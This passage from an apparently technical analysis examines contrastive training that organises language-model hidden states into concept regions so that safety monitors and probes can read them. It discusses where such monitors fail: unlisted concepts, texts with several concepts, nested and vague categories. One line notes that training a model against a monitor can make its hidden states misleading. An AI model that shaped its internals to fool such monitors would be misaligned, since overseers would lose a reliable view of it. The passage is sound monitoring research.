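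David and Fomin also added a short instruction after each request, telling the model to begin its answer by classifying the input. This raised the HarmBench figure to 91%. Across all collections, the average gain was 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but only 0.6 for Qwen, which was already close to the maximum. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well as "malicious" and "benign". Without the instruction, harmful requests from different collections differed from harmless ones along different directions in Gemma, and the instruction aligned these directions. This is close to what contrastive training aims for, but it requires no change to the model's weights.

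All these failures are accidental. Training a model against a monitor can also make its hidden states misleading.

### Concepts missing from the list

The theorem and most of the probe studies deal with known concepts in unfamiliar texts. A concept left out of training is harder, because training gives it no region and may not move its hidden states at all. Ponde and colleagues saw a related problem in networks trained to classify photographs. Pictures of cats, of dogs and of cars each produced consistent activations. Microscope images and rangoli (South Asian decorative patterns), which were not training classes, produced much less consistent activations, and the networks gave these images many unrelated labels.

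Nearest-mean reading assigns every text to one of the listed concepts, even a text that fits none of them. TELLME's six safety concepts are safe text and five harms that don't include self-harm, so advice on self-harm would be labelled either safe or as one of those five harms. A monitor could report "none of these" when a text's similarity to every concept mean is low, but this works only if texts about unlisted concepts lie far from every listed concept's region.

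Chen and colleagues used only the five kinds of harm in BeaverTails that had enough examples. The dataset also has labels for other harms, such as self-harm and drug abuse, so they could test directly whether examples of these land near the harmful regions or the safe one after training.

### Texts that carry two concepts

Real texts often contain several concepts, but Chen and colleagues excluded such texts from their harmful training data. If the regions for violence and discrimination lie at right angles, the hidden state of a text that contains both equally might lie halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. Nearest-mean reading would report only the concept whose mean was slightly closer. Using a separate threshold for each concept could detect both.

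Adding texts that contain two concepts to the training would not help by itself. If a text is equally similar to examples of violence and discrimination, and it is trained with a violence example as the positive and a discrimination example as the only negative, the InfoNCE loss is log 2, or 0.69, at any temperature. The model can lower this loss only by moving the text away from discrimination, a concept it contains. In another batch, where the text is labelled as discrimination, the loss would push it the opposite way. To avoid this, trainers would have to leave out negative pairs that share any concept.

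### Concepts that contain others

InfoNCE treats all labels as equally different, although some are parts of the same larger concept. Three of TELLME's seven branches of mathematics are prealgebra, algebra and intermediate algebra. The loss separates these from one another as well as from geometry, and it pushes the closest ones apart hardest.

As a simple model, suppose each branch's hidden state is the sum of a part shared by all branches and a part of its own, with all these parts at right angles. The cosine between two branches is then the shared part's fraction of the squared length. In Llama, training raised the average angle between branches from 38.7 to 84.3 degrees, so this fraction would have fallen from 78% to 10%. Combined with the reported distances, the model implies that each branch's own part grew from about 10 to 28 units while the shared part shrank from about 18 to 9.

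Part of what the branches shared was probably common to all texts, but whatever marked the texts as mathematical is likely to have become weaker relative to the rest. A probe could still detect mathematics by adding up the directions of the seven branches. Those directions would not help it with a problem from an eighth branch, such as statistics, which might be harder to detect as mathematics than before. Losing this shared content may also have contributed to the collapse on GSM8K when Chen and colleagues trained on mathematics without the KL term.

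### Vague concepts and long lists

Some concepts have no clear boundary, and contrastive training can't supply one that the labels lack. In unmodified models, for example, hate speech and other tweets overlap almost completely. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and people would give each text its more fitting label only 80% of the time. With negatives drawn at random, the best possible InfoNCE score depends on how much more likely two texts are to be paired as positives than to be drawn together by chance. That ratio is 1.36 for two texts of the same kind and 0.64 for texts of different kinds, compared with 2 and 0 if the labels were unmistakable. At a temperature of 0.1, the ideal cosines in the 80% case would differ by only about 0.08.

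When examples are limited, a large model can do better than this ideal on the training set by memorising each text's label. The regions would then look well separated, but the separation would follow accidental features of those texts. Measuring the angle on new texts labelled by other people would reveal the difference, but measuring it on the training texts would not.

Chen and colleagues separated at most seven concepts in any one model, but the space has room for many more. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. Even the closest pair among a million random directions would be about 83 degrees apart, wider than the 74 to 77 degrees that TELLME reached on safety data.

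Other limits would appear much sooner. At 1,600 examples per concept, a list of 1,000 concepts would need 1.6 million labelled texts, and nearly all of them would contain several of the concepts. Each of TELLME's LoRA corrections can also change the output of its weight matrix along at most 16 directions. That is ample for six concepts, but a long list would need many layers acting together or corrections with more directions.
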